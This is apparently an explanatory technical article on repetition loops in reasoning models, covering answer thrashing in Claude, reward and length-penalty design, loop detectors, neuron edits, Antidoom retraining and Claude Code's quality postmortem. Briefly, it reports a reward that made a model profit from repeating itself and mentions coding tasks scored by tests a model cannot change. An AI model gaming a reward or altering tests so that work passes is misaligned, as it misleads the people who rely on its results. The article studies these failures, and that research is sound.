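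Two tools for examining the model's activations support this explanation. The first traced the written "48" to an internal feature that promotes that number and was active while the model read the problem, before any calculation. The second, which describes activations in words, identified a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48. This is good evidence that the model had memorised the wrong answer, though it comes from a single transcript. Training a copy of the model with a corrected answer key would test whether the error caused the thrashing.

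This self-correction loop differs from the repetition that Yeo and colleagues found. Their model got more reward by repeating itself, whereas Claude would have got just as much by writing 48 straight away. A penalty on repeated text might shorten the episode but would not fix the wrong habit. Developers could instead treat thrashing as a warning and check the answer key for the problems that trigger it.

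Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude Opus 4.6 thrashed. It estimates that a feature representing panic and anxiety was active in about 0.5% of training episodes, but the feature was also active in many long traces with no expressed distress. The earlier Claude Opus 4.5 also thrashed. Anthropic did not see this kind of distressed reasoning in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6 and doesn't expect it to be common outside training.

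Anthropic also includes a section on answer thrashing in its later system card for Claude Mythos Preview, among other observations that may bear on the model's welfare. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes the model's overall emotional tone during training as neutral to mildly positive, but such a model could still thrash on a few badly labelled problems.

### Do brevity rewards cause loops?

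The rewards that produced repetition in these experiments favoured longer answers, at least when they were wrong. A reward for brevity should discourage repetition, because a model that loops until its output limit writes the longest answer it can and so receives the largest penalty when every token is penalised equally.

Length penalties that apply only to correct answers give less protection against loops, because a loop that never reaches an answer scores zero, the same as a short wrong answer. In *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025) report that about 10% of outputs in their early experiments were excessively repetitive and therefore abnormally long. To discourage this, they gave answers over the length limit a score of −1, compared with 0 for other wrong answers and 1 for correct ones.

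The extra penalty can make ordinary wrong answers more probable. If a group has three ordinary wrong answers and one overlong answer, the mean score is −0.25. The three wrong answers score above the mean, so GRPO would reinforce them. Tan and colleagues prevent this by capping the advantage of every wrong answer at zero.

The full method, DEPO, also rewards short correct answers and gives less credit to text written after the model first reaches the correct answer. A second model finds that point, and a program counts the redundant checks that follow. One such check reduces the credit for the later text to 80%, four reduce it to 57%, and it never falls below 50%.

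Ordinary GRPO produced about 110 overlong answers in every 1,024, or 10.7%, while DEPO produced one or two. On four mathematics tests, the seven-billion-parameter model averaged 4,656 tokens per answer after DEPO and 7,263 after GRPO, with almost the same accuracy. Tan and colleagues attribute the overlong answers mainly to repeated checks and repeated tokens. A method that rewards brevity can therefore produce far fewer runaway outputs, but the two methods differ in several ways, and the score of −1 may account for most of the reduction.

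They also removed parts of DEPO one at a time and counted the redundant checks in each answer.

| Training | Average tokens | Redundant checks per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full DEPO | 4,656 | 3.5 |
| Without the length penalty | 5,174 | 3.4 |
| Without reduced credit for later text | 4,944 | 4.8 |

Removing the length penalty barely changed the number of checks, so rewarding brevity neither caused repeated checking nor reduced it much in this experiment. Giving less credit for text after the correct answer reduced it more.

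An answer stuck in an endless loop runs until it reaches the token limit, so the average answer length puts an upper bound on the share of such answers. Huang and colleagues tested their models with a limit of about 32,800 tokens. After HAPO, GSM8K answers averaged 661 tokens, so no more than 2% can have reached the limit. AIME answers averaged 8,171 tokens, which gives an upper bound of 25%. Before training, the bounds were about 6% and 45%. The actual shares could be much lower in every case, so this doesn't prove that loops became rarer, but endless loops can't have been common on GSM8K after training.

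The closest thing to a counterexample is Mukherjee's run with 20-character summaries, in which the model filled its token limit with random numbers. But the output didn't repeat a passage and received a very poor reward, so the run doesn't show that rewarding brevity made looping score well. Yeo and colleagues' reward is also a partial counterexample because it favoured shorter correct answers, but it scored wrong answers higher when they were longer, which explains the repetition.

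A brevity reward can also fail to suppress loops if GRPO divides by response length. Suppose a group contains a correct answer of 500 tokens, a wrong answer of 500 and a wrong answer that loops for 5,000. With a flat penalty of 0.0001 per token, their rewards are 0.95, −0.05 and −0.50, and the mean is about 0.13. This example omits the division by the standard deviation, which doesn't affect the ratio between the weights.

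| Answer | Advantage | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 500 tokens | +0.82 | +0.0016 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −0.18 | −0.0004 |
| Wrong, loops for 5,000 tokens | −0.63 | −0.0001 |

The loop has the lowest reward, but training discourages each of its tokens only about a third as strongly as each token of the short wrong answer. The brevity reward doesn't cause the loop in this example, but it penalises the loop less effectively than you would expect from the rewards.

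In deployed products, dropping earlier text to save tokens can make a model repeat work, but the cause is the lost context rather than the reward. None of the experiments described here counted loops in two training runs that differed only in a brevity reward. Researchers could run a fairly simple test by training two copies of a small reasoning model on the same problems, one with the brevity reward and one without, and applying the same loop detector to both at several temperatures. They would need to count loops in wrong answers separately, because a length penalty applied only to correct answers does not penalise those loops.

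## Detecting loops, self-correction and retraining

A loop detector can count repeated sequences in the text or read the model's activations, which may change before the text does. Counting is simple, but detectors differ in what they count as a loop. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared their own detector with the one from Antidoom, the retraining method in Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026). They tested both on 81 outputs in which Google's Gemma 4 models listed things such as television episodes or constellations. Human reviewers judged 44 of the outputs repetitive and 37 not.

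| Detector | What counts as a loop | Repetitive outputs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazaridis and colleagues | The output ends in a span of 5 to 40 tokens repeated at least three times, or contains four lines in a row with the same content | 36 of 44 | 5 of 37 |
| Antidoom | A span of up to 1,024 characters occurs at least four times in a row and fills at least 60 characters | 26 of 44 | 1 of 37 |

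Antidoom's detector missed most lists that had started repeating one answer, such as "48. Volans; 49. Volans", because the changing number means no span repeats exactly. The other detector ignores list numbers, but it missed long blocks of checking and restarting. On 400 outputs from a different model, Qwen3.5-4B, Antidoom's detector flagged 181 and the other flagged only 74, so loop rates from studies that use different detectors cannot be compared directly.

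Counting repeats is harder for agents, which act in a program or on a computer, because repeating an action can be useful once the situation has changed. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) therefore counts pairs of a state and an action. The state includes details such as the agent's location and available actions, but excludes the step number and the history, which change even during a loop. If the agent proposes an action it has already taken twice in the same state, a language model takes over for up to two actions.

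*CANDID* (2026), a method for agents that operate a computer, uses a rule to flag suspicious patterns, such as repeated clicks near one spot or repeated scrolling. It then prompts the model separately to check whether the proposed action would continue an unproductive loop. This prompt leaves out the rule's evidence to avoid biasing the answer.

### Word Salad Chopper

To catch repetition in slightly different words, *Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) splits each reasoning trace at its paragraph breaks and uses a small model to compare the paragraphs' meanings. It labels a paragraph "word salad" if its similarity to an earlier one is at least 0.99, where 1 is identical. With greedy decoding, such paragraphs contained 62% of the tokens that DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model wrote on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

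Comparing each new paragraph with all the earlier ones is too slow to do while the model is writing. Xie and colleagues replaced the comparison with a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the model's activations by a fixed weight, adds up the results and checks the total against a threshold.

1. The researchers collect 1,000 reasoning traces from the model and find the point in each where sustained repetition begins. They train the classifier to separate the paragraphs before that point from those after it.
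2. While the model writes, the classifier reads its activations at every paragraph break.
3. When the classifier flags two paragraphs in a row, the program cuts the trace there.
4. The program adds a short prompt to continue and gives the model a fixed number of tokens in which to finish.

The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Test and temperature | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens saved |
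|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, greedy | 90.0% | 90.5% | 25% |
| MATH500, greedy | 87.6% | 86.8% | 31% |
| GPQA Diamond, greedy | 45.0% | 42.4% | 54% |
| GSM8K, 0.6 | 89.8% | 90.0% | 3% |
| MATH500, 0.6 | 90.8% | 90.4% | 11% |
| AIME 2025, 0.6 | 37.9% | 36.3% | 20% |
| GPQA Diamond, 0.6 | 43.4% | 43.4% | 14% |

The savings are largest under greedy decoding, where the model repeats itself most. They are modest at a temperature of 0.6, which is closer to normal use. The largest drop in accuracy, on GPQA Diamond, is five questions out of 198.

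The prompt to continue matters as much as the cut. On GSM8K at a temperature of 0.6, cutting responses without the prompt lowered accuracy from 89.8% to 78.2%. A cut can lower accuracy only by interrupting responses that would have ended correctly, so the classifier must have stopped many that were not permanently stuck. With the prompt, the model recovered almost all of those answers.

Some responses start looping again after the cut, although the fixed budget limits the waste. Developers also have to train a new classifier for each model, and its accuracy varies. It labelled 94% of paragraphs correctly on GPQA Diamond but only 78% on the 2025 AIME at a temperature of 0.6.

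### Ideas repeat before words

Word Salad Chopper reacts once repetition has begun. Duan and colleagues looked for earlier signs using LoopBench, their set of 700 loop-provoking problems. Besides long division and the Tower of Hanoi, the problems cover square roots, Newton's method, puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, route planning and logical paradoxes. The instructions forbid the model to skip any step. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model looped on 62% of these problems but only 7% of the 2025 AIME problems, so rates on this stress test don't indicate how often models loop in everyday use.

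Duan and colleagues tracked a model's ideas separately from its wording by averaging its final-layer activations over each sentence and sorting the sentences into 200 clusters. In traces that ended in a loop of sentences, the model was already returning to the same few clusters before any text repeated, expressing similar ideas in different words. Words such as "But" and "Wait" also became unusually frequent just before the loop, as the model kept abandoning and restarting its attempts. Loops of digits began differently, usually when a long calculation filled the recent text with a regular pattern such as a row of zeros.

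The researchers trace the persistence of loops to the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. Most of the attention goes to the first few tokens and the most recent ones, so the weights form a V when plotted against position. This pattern is efficient in ordinary writing, but once copies of a sentence fill the recent text, the model attends mainly to those copies, which could help explain self-reinforcement.

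Duan and colleagues used the early signs to build an alarm for loops of sentences. A linear classifier gives each sentence a score x, which is higher when the activations look more like those in a loop. The program then keeps a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + x − r)

Here r is the average score in traces that don't loop. The alarm goes off when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row. If x − r is 1, −2, 1, 1 and 1 for five sentences, the totals are 1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. The low second score cancels the isolated high score at the start, but the three consecutive high scores at the end add up.

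Across eight models, the alarm went off before 64% to 76% of loops, on average about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens ahead. It also went off in 24% to 34% of traces that never looped. Without the requirement that the total stay high, it caught 72% to 86% of loops but raised false alarms in 40% to 62% of traces that never looped.

These false alarm rates would be a serious problem in ordinary use. The test sets contained similar numbers of looping and normal traces, whereas most real responses don't loop. If 3% of responses looped, an alarm with the rates for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model (74% for early warnings and 24% for false alarms) would give 22 early warnings and 233 false alarms in every 1,000 responses. An operator who cut off a response at each alarm would mostly interrupt healthy reasoning.

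De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, set each detector's threshold so that no more than 5% of healthy responses in a validation set raised an alarm. At a 5% rate, the healthy responses among the same 1,000 would raise about 49 false alarms. They then checked whether the first alarm in each looping response came before the loop. They tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters on mathematics, code, instruction following and medical reasoning, at a temperature of 0.7.

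The linear classifiers were trained on activations to raise an alarm from 256 tokens before a loop. On Apertus-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, most first alarms came before the loop, with a median lead of 137 to 232 tokens, but on Mistral-7B most came after it had started. Six simple rules that used only the text or the model's confidence gave early warning hardly more often than alarms placed at random. Activations therefore carry an early signal that the text lacks, at least in some models.

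The study also explains why a high accuracy figure can mislead. Looping responses run to the token limit, so a rule that checks only whether a response reached the limit gets an almost perfect score for telling looping responses from healthy ones. But the rule can't give early warning, because it detects a loop only after all the tokens have been generated. The standard accuracy score also barely differed between layers of Apertus-8B, although the best layer gave seven times as much coverage of the 256 tokens before a loop as the worst. Duan and colleagues' classifiers told loops from normal reasoning with over 99% accuracy, but their early-warning results were much weaker.

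### Changing what the model can look back at

An operator who detects a loop can also intervene inside the model. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) deletes the results for the repeated text from this cache. The repetition stays in the output, but the model can no longer attend to it.

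LoopGuard watches the last 256 tokens and looks for three signs:

- Fewer than 20% of the tokens are distinct.
- A compression program shrinks the text to less than 12% of its size.
- The model has given its top choice a probability above 90% for at least six tokens in a row.

If at least two signs are present and further checks show persistent repetition, LoopGuard rebuilds the cache. It keeps the first 32 tokens (which usually contain the instructions), an evenly spaced sample of the older text, and some recent text without the repeated part.

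The researchers tested LoopGuard on two small models, with 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, using prompts designed to cause loops. Their test set is also called LoopBench but is unrelated to Duan and colleagues' set. Under greedy decoding, LoopGuard cut the loop rate from 94–100% to 1–3% and raised the share of distinct tokens from about 10% to about 50%. Most responses needed three to five interventions because the models kept falling back into repetition.

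These figures measure repetition, not whether the models completed the task. On a separate question-answering test, LoopGuard scored 53.6, compared with 50.5 for a full cache, so the deletions did not harm ordinary answers on that test. Pruning the cache continuously, without waiting for signs of a loop, left a loop rate of 80%. LoopGuard may miss loops in which the model keeps changing its words, because the count of distinct tokens and the compression program might not detect them.

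*When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to cover reworded loops as well. Its classifier sorts a response into direct answering, useful reflection, excessive reflection or verbatim looping. The classifier uses the length of the response so far and two measures of attention, one of which is the share that goes to the prompt. When it predicts excessive reflection or looping, their method shifts the model's attention towards the pattern found in normal reasoning.

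The classifier's accuracy averaged 89.8% across five models, though some of that may come from length alone. Shifting the attention cut the average loop rate by 9.8 percentage points. This supports the view that abnormal attention helps sustain loops, but the effect is much smaller than the one LoopGuard achieved on its own prompts.

### When a model registers a loop and doesn't stop

Xie and colleagues describe reasoning models as "self-aware" when they are looping, because a classifier can detect the loop from their activations. The classifier's success shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it to decide what to write next. Under greedy decoding on GPQA Diamond, about 96% of the paragraphs that the 7-billion-parameter model wrote after sustained repetition began were still word salad, compared with 43% at a temperature of 0.6. This difference suggests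 that randomness did more than any recognition of the loop to help the model resume useful work.

A model may keep looping even after it states that it is looping. When Lazaridis and colleagues asked the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model for every episode of the television series *The Wire*, it generated thousands of tokens about the title of one episode. It gave a title, rejected it, wrote "I am looping" and wrote that it would list the titles correctly, but it still didn't settle on an answer. In other runs, the model kept repeating a short phrase of self-correction word for word. During answer thrashing, Claude Opus 4.6 also commented on its error while repeating it.

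Self-correction works when the model can tell a better answer from a worse one. For example, it can redo a sum and compare the results. If it has never reliably learned the title of an episode, trying again only produces another guess, and rejecting that guess brings it no closer to the right one. Lazaridis and colleagues suggest that the model treats its own uncertain revisions as new evidence.

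Turning on a model's reasoning trace doesn't necessarily help in such cases. The 31-billion-parameter model looped in five of eight attempts to list the episodes of *The Wire* with its trace on, but never with it off. Two smaller Gemma 4 models, however, looped about as often in either mode across all the lists.

### Editing a few neurons

Lazaridis and colleagues wanted to remove these loops by editing the model's weights directly, without retraining. They worked on four Gemma 4 models, which in order of size are E2B, E4B, 26B and 31B. The prompts asked for lists such as the episodes of *Firefly*, the 88 constellations or the first 151 Pokémon. For the worst combination of model and prompt, seven of eight responses looped.

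A neuron here is a single unit in a layer of the network, and its outgoing weights determine what it adds to the model's calculation. The researchers followed these steps to find neurons that promote loops.

1. They recorded a response that reliably looped.
2. They switched off parts of each layer in turn and measured how the probability of the looping token changed.
3. In the most promising layers, they estimated how much each neuron raised or lowered that probability.
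4. They edited the highest-ranked neurons and generated complete responses to see whether the loops went away.

The last step was necessary because the layer with the strongest effect on a single token was not always the best one to edit. In E2B, the most effective edit was several layers earlier.

The 26B model needed a different edit. Much of its processing happens in groups of neurons called experts, and it uses only some of them for each token. The researchers switched off three experts that became far more active during a loop. They then tested all four edited models with new random seeds on six prompts they had not used to choose the edits.

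| Model | Edit | Loops before | Loops after |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | One neuron reversed, another strengthened | 6 of 96 | 1 of 96 |
| E4B | 3 of 430,080 neurons switched off | 18 of 96 | 2 of 96 |
| 26B | 3 of 3,840 experts switched off | 9 of 96 | 6 of 96 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons switched off | 13 of 96 | 3 of 96 |

In total, loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 responses, but all the loops occurred on four prompts that reworded the original ones. The two new lists, of American states and chemical elements, caused no loops before or after the edits, so the test doesn't show that the edits would prevent loops on other tasks.

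The single-neuron edit named in the paper's title did worse than the two-neuron version. Reversing one neuron in E2B removed all 13 loops from the 128 responses used to choose the edit. On the 96 new responses, the edit prevented five of the six loops but caused three others, leaving four.

The researchers also compared each edit with five random edits of the same size in the same layers. The chosen edit for E4B beat all five, with and without a reasoning trace, but the edit to the 26B model did no better than random ones. When the researchers repeated the search on other looping responses, the ranking of neurons changed considerably. They therefore don't claim to have found a circuit responsible for loops in general.

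General benchmarks showed no clear loss of ability, but the edited E2B model became worse at completing lists. The share of its responses that ended naturally fell from 91% to 78%, and the average share of required items it listed fell from 80% to 70%.

A larger problem appeared when the researchers gave the 26B and 31B models higher limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. They used three of the hardest prompts and left the reasoning trace on. Together, the two models produced 96 responses before the edits and 96 after.

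| Outcome | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim loop to the limit | 41 | 16 |
| List collapsed onto one answer | 2 | 6 |
| Endless self-correction | 23 | 55 |
| Ended naturally | 30 | 19 |

The edits removed more than half of the verbatim loops, but endless self-correction more than doubled and fewer responses finished. The models still lacked the facts they needed, so blocking one kind of failure led to another. A detector that counts only exact repeats would have shown an improvement.

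The edit may also have removed a useful check. Before listing the constellations, the unedited 31B model often went through the alphabet and noted that none began with W, X, Y or Z. At the 4,000-token limit, it completed the list in five of eight attempts. The edited model completed it in only one, and its other attempts lacked the alphabetical check.

In the 26B model, the researchers switched off experts that were active during long self-correction. This removed some late loops but caused new ones in five of eight attempts at the Pokémon list. Self-correction may therefore depend on the same parts of the model as ordinary checking.

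A mild repetition penalty during sampling helped more responses finish. With it, 52 of 96 responses from the edited models and 47 from the unedited models ended naturally without a loop, so most of the improvement came from the penalty. A list that ends naturally can still be wrong, so a model that doesn't know a title needs to look it up or leave the entry blank.

### Training a model away from the start of a loop

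Antidoom retrains the model at the point where it begins to repeat itself. Suppose a trace repeats "Wait, check the sum" over and over. The first "Wait" may begin a sensible check. Antidoom targets the second "Wait", the first token of the first repeat, and trains the model to prefer something else there.

Liquid AI, which develops small language models, first generates low-temperature responses to prompts that tend to cause loops. For each loop, it records the text up to the first repeat, the token that started the repeat and up to 20 plausible alternatives from the model's own ranking. It collects about 20,000 examples. Using several alternatives spreads the probability among them, so one overused token is less likely to replace another.

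In an early version of Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B model, the tokens that most often started a loop were "the" (11.4%), "So" (4.5%), "Alternatively" (3.2%), "Wait" (2.6%) and "But" (2.5%). Together they started only about a quarter of the loops, so banning a short list of words would not have solved the problem. These words are also useful in normal reasoning, so Antidoom reduces the share of examples that involve the most common ones to avoid suppressing them too strongly.

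The training method is called final token preference optimisation, because it trains only the last token of each example. *Jais 3*, the report on six Arabic and English models, gives the formula. For each alternative, the loss that training tries to reduce is:

loss = weight × ln(1 + e^(2 − margin))

The margin is the alternative token's logit minus the logit of the token that started the loop. The weight is (2 − margin) ÷ 2, limited to between 0 and 1. At a margin of −1, the weight is 1 and the loss is about 3.05. At a margin of 1, the loss falls to about 0.66. At a margin of 2, the alternative is about seven times as probable as the token that started the loop, so the loss is zero and training stops increasing the margin. A further term penalises changes to the logits of all the other tokens, to preserve the rest of the model's behaviour.

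Liquid AI stops training early, when about 35% of the alternatives have become more probable than the token that started the loop. One such alternative is enough for greedy decoding to pick a different token. Longer training tended to make the model worse and often created new loops.

### Results from the developer and from others

Liquid AI reports that Antidoom cut the share of LFM2.5-2.6B's responses that looped from 10.2% to 1.4% on hard mathematics and coding prompts. For Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding, the share fell from 22.9% to 1%. Both models also scored higher on benchmarks. The company attributes its own model's gains entirely to reduced looping, because the training examples contain nothing new about mathematics or code.

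With the loops gone, both models did best at low temperatures and became less accurate near a temperature of 1. Before the training, raising the temperature had improved LFM2.5-2.6B's scores. Developers often recommend higher temperatures so that reasoning models can explore more approaches, but Liquid AI suspects that much of the apparent benefit comes from avoiding loops.

One round of training can expose new loops. When the model stops choosing the token that used to start a loop, it generates different text, in which another token may start a loop. Liquid AI recommends generating new responses and training again on the loops that remain.

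The method's developer produced all these results, one of them on its own model. The team behind Jais 3, based mainly at a university in Abu Dhabi, applied the method to its own six models, using about 10,500 to 11,500 examples per model, and published the results in November 2026. The loop rates in the table are averages over temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

| Model size (parameters) | Before | After Antidoom training | After later RL |
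|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 31.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 3.7 billion | 15.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion | 14.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 32 billion | 6.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 36 billion | 9.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 375 billion | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

Antidoom worked at every model size tested, including a model about a hundred times larger than those Liquid AI had tested. The 3,061 test prompts did not overlap with the prompts used to find training examples. The RL that followed did not bring the loops back, and part of its reward penalised repetition. Antidoom also raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on Arabic benchmarks by about two points.

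The Jais team counted loops with the same detector it had used to choose the training examples. In the Gemma 4 comparison, that detector missed 18 of the 44 outputs that human reviewers considered repetitive. These figures may therefore omit some of the repetition that remained in the Jais models.

In a more demanding test, Lazaridis and colleagues followed the Antidoom recipe to train their own version of Qwen3.5-4B and compared it with a version in which they had reversed 100 neurons. They used 400 new prompts from a source chosen to provoke loops, and also recorded whether each response ended by itself.

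| Version of Qwen3.5-4B | Loops found by Antidoom's detector | Responses that ended naturally |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 181 of 400 | 95 of 400 |
| 100 neurons reversed | 104 of 400 | 166 of 400 |
| Antidoom training | 0 of 400 | 189 of 400 |

Antidoom training removed every loop that either detector could find, and accuracy held up on seven benchmarks. But of the 181 responses that had originally looped, 113 still ran to the token limit and would have reached the user unfinished. Some may have been long but productive, and others may have repeated the same ideas in new words.

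The same study supports Liquid AI's advice to stop early. A version trained on all the examples still looped in 26 of 400 responses by Antidoom's count, and did much worse on six of the seven benchmarks. The method also seems to need plenty of loops to train on. For Gemma 4's E4B model, it produced only 2,080 examples, and training on them left the number of loops unchanged at 18 of 96, whereas switching off three neurons had cut that number to two.

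## Brevity limits in deployed products and how operators monitor them

A company can make an AI product faster and cheaper without retraining the model, by changing how much the model thinks, rereads or writes. Anthropic made three such changes to Claude Code, its coding tool, in March and April 2026, and each made the tool worse for some users. Anthropic's April postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces users' complaints to these changes.

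| Change | In effect | Intended saving | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April | Waiting time and tokens | The tool seemed less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Cost and delay of resuming a session | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| Word limits in the prompt | 16 to 20 April | Output tokens | Worse code |

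Anthropic was trying to save time and tokens, and doing so reduced quality. No model gamed a reward in this case. The changes did not alter the models' weights or affect the API, which developers use to call the models directly.

### Lower default effort

Claude Code's default effort was high when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Some users then found the model occasionally thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, the model was slightly less capable at medium effort but much faster on most tasks, and it avoided the longest waits. The company made medium the default on 4 March.

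Users soon reported that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic added a notice at startup and a more visible effort selector, but most people stayed on medium. On 7 April Anthropic reversed the decision, and it now sets the default effort level at high or above.

Anthropic had seen this loss of quality in its tests and judged it acceptable in exchange for speed. An average can understate such a loss for the people it affects. Suppose 80% of tasks are easy and the model solves 95% of them at either effort setting, but it solves 75% of hard tasks at high effort and 60% at medium. The overall success rate falls only from 91% to 88%, but someone who brings only hard tasks sees a drop of 15 percentage points.

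### A caching change that erased earlier reasoning

When Claude works on a program, it makes tool calls, which are requests for actions such as editing a file or running a command. Claude Code normally keeps the reasoning behind these calls in the conversation history, so that the reasons for each edit remain available to the model. The system caches the processed history between requests but clears the cache after a period of inactivity, so the first request after an hour's break was slow and expensive. On 26 March, Anthropic began deleting old reasoning from sessions resumed after such a break, to shorten the text that the system had to process. The deletion was supposed to happen once, when the session resumed.

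A bug removed Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, so each request kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach.

The resulting repetition occurred because the deleted text would have shown the model that it had already tried something. This differs from a verbatim loop, in which earlier copies of the text sustain the repetition.

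The bug also defeated the purpose of the change. A cache can reuse processed text only where a new request matches the old one, and the repeated deletions kept breaking the match. Anthropic believes this is why some users used up their limits faster than expected.

The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test and everyday use by staff. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce internally. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on 10 April. It later asked two models to review the code that had introduced the bug. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

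### Word limits in the prompt

Opus 4.7 writes more than its predecessor, which helps on hard problems but uses more tokens. While preparing Claude Code for the new model, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless they needed more detail.

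Anthropic tested the change internally for several weeks, saw no decline on the evaluations it had chosen, and released the change alongside Opus 4.7 on 16 April. When it later investigated the complaints, it ran a broader set of evaluations and an ablation, removing lines from the prompt one at a time to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

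A single drop among many evaluations could be chance, but this is less likely when two models show it. Anthropic says the limit caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt, but doesn't explain how. One possibility is that the model plans its next step in the text between tool calls, where the limit had no exception. The weeks of testing missed the problem because the evaluations didn't cover what had got worse, so running them for longer would probably not have helped.

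The timing of the three changes made them harder to diagnose. The lower effort and the caching bug overlapped from 26 March to 7 April, none of the changes was active between 10 and 16 April, and then the word limits took effect. Each change also affected a different share of sessions. Together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline, which Anthropic at first found hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

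Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue testing individual lines. Instructions written for one model will apply only to that model. Changes that might make the tool less capable will go through a trial period and a gradual release. More of Anthropic's staff will also use the public version of Claude Code, which makes them more likely to encounter the same bugs as other users.

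### Loops in other products

Other companies have confirmed that models in their products get stuck in loops. Between June and early August 2025, users of Google's Gemini chatbot reported sessions full of repeated self-criticism, which the AI Incident Database lists as *Incident 1173*. In a coding session described by PC Gamer, Gemini wrote that it was a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species and eventually "all possible and impossible universes". It then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times. This order fits Duan and colleagues' finding that models often repeat an idea in new words before they repeat text exactly.

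On 7 August, Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, called the behaviour an "annoying infinite looping bug" and said the company was working on a fix. According to Windows Central, a Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company had already released some updates to reduce the problem. Neither statement identifies the cause, so the incident is not evidence that a brevity measure or training reward produces loops.

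Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, had a similar problem in 2026. In a thread on the company's forum, *Agent Enters Infinite Reasoning Loop During Normal Usage*, a user reported that the agent kept repeating the same reasoning and never answered. The user was in Auto mode, in which Cursor chooses the model. According to the reply, this was a known issue, and Cursor's loop detection sometimes misses loops in the model's reasoning.

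The reply suggested stopping the agent and starting a new chat, or choosing a specific model. A new chat may help because it removes the repeated text. The thread doesn't show why the loop started, and again nothing connects it to a length limit.

### Measuring length and quality together

An operator who wants shorter answers needs a measure of quality that doesn't depend on length. For a coding tool, this could be the share of tasks whose code passes tests that the model can't change. The two measures can then be combined:

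tokens per completed task = average tokens per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

Suppose a tool uses 10,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, so it uses 12,500 tokens per completed task. A new setting cuts the average attempt to 8,000 tokens. If the success rate falls to 60%, the tool uses about 13,300 tokens per completed task, which is more than before even though each attempt uses 20% fewer. The break-even success rate is 8,000 ÷ 12,500, or 64%. Even above that rate, the change may be bad for users, because the calculation leaves out the time they spend finding and repairing failures.

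Small losses of quality are hard to measure. If the old version solves 70% of 500 tasks and the new one solves 67% of 500 different tasks, the standard error of the difference, which is its typical variation by chance, is:

√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 500 + 0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.029

A three-point drop is then no larger than ordinary noise. Each version would need about 1,900 tasks for the drop to be twice the standard error.

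Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the number. Suppose the new version fails 5% of tasks that the old one solved, and solves 2% that the old one failed. The drop is still three points, but tasks with the same result under both versions no longer add noise:

standard error = √((share lost + share gained − drop²) ÷ tasks)

About 310 tasks are now enough. The operator can also read the tasks that newly fail, which may reveal what the change broke.

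Average length can hide a fault too. *GPT-5.5's reasoning gets stuck at 516 tokens* (2026) recounts one developer's audit of 390,195 responses logged by Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In 3,363 of them, the model used exactly 516 reasoning tokens. Other responses clustered at 1,034 and 1,552. This regular spacing of 518 tokens points more to a fixed step in the system than to the model itself determining when to stop.

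Another developer ran the same hard problem ten times. Four runs stopped at 516 reasoning tokens and all gave wrong answers, while the other six used 6,000 to 8,000 tokens and were all correct. If length and correctness were unrelated, a split this clean would occur once in 210 times. The ten runs averaged roughly 4,400 tokens, but none was close to that length. A histogram of response lengths would have shown the two groups.

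OpenAI had not given a cause when the article appeared, and the developer who did the audit did not regard it as proof of hidden truncation. The article's headline rates are 44.0% for GPT-5.5 and 1.3% for other models. These must be shares of some smaller set than all 390,195 responses, because 1.3% of that total is already more than 3,363.

### Testing prompt lines and releasing changes gradually

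Removing one line at a time from a prompt can reveal a harmful instruction, but two instructions can interact. In this invented example, A and B are lines in a prompt, and each cell gives the share of tasks the model completes.

| | Neither line | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lines do harm only together | 70% | 70% | 70% | 66% |
| Either line does the same harm | 70% | 66% | 66% | 66% |

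In the top row, a developer who tries A in a prompt without B sees no harm. The harm shows only when A is removed from the finished prompt and success rises from 66% to 70%. In the bottom row, removing A from the finished prompt changes nothing, because B still causes the harm. This could easily happen when two lines ask for brevity in different words. Developers therefore need to test related lines both separately and together, and to repeat the tests when the rest of the prompt or the model changes.

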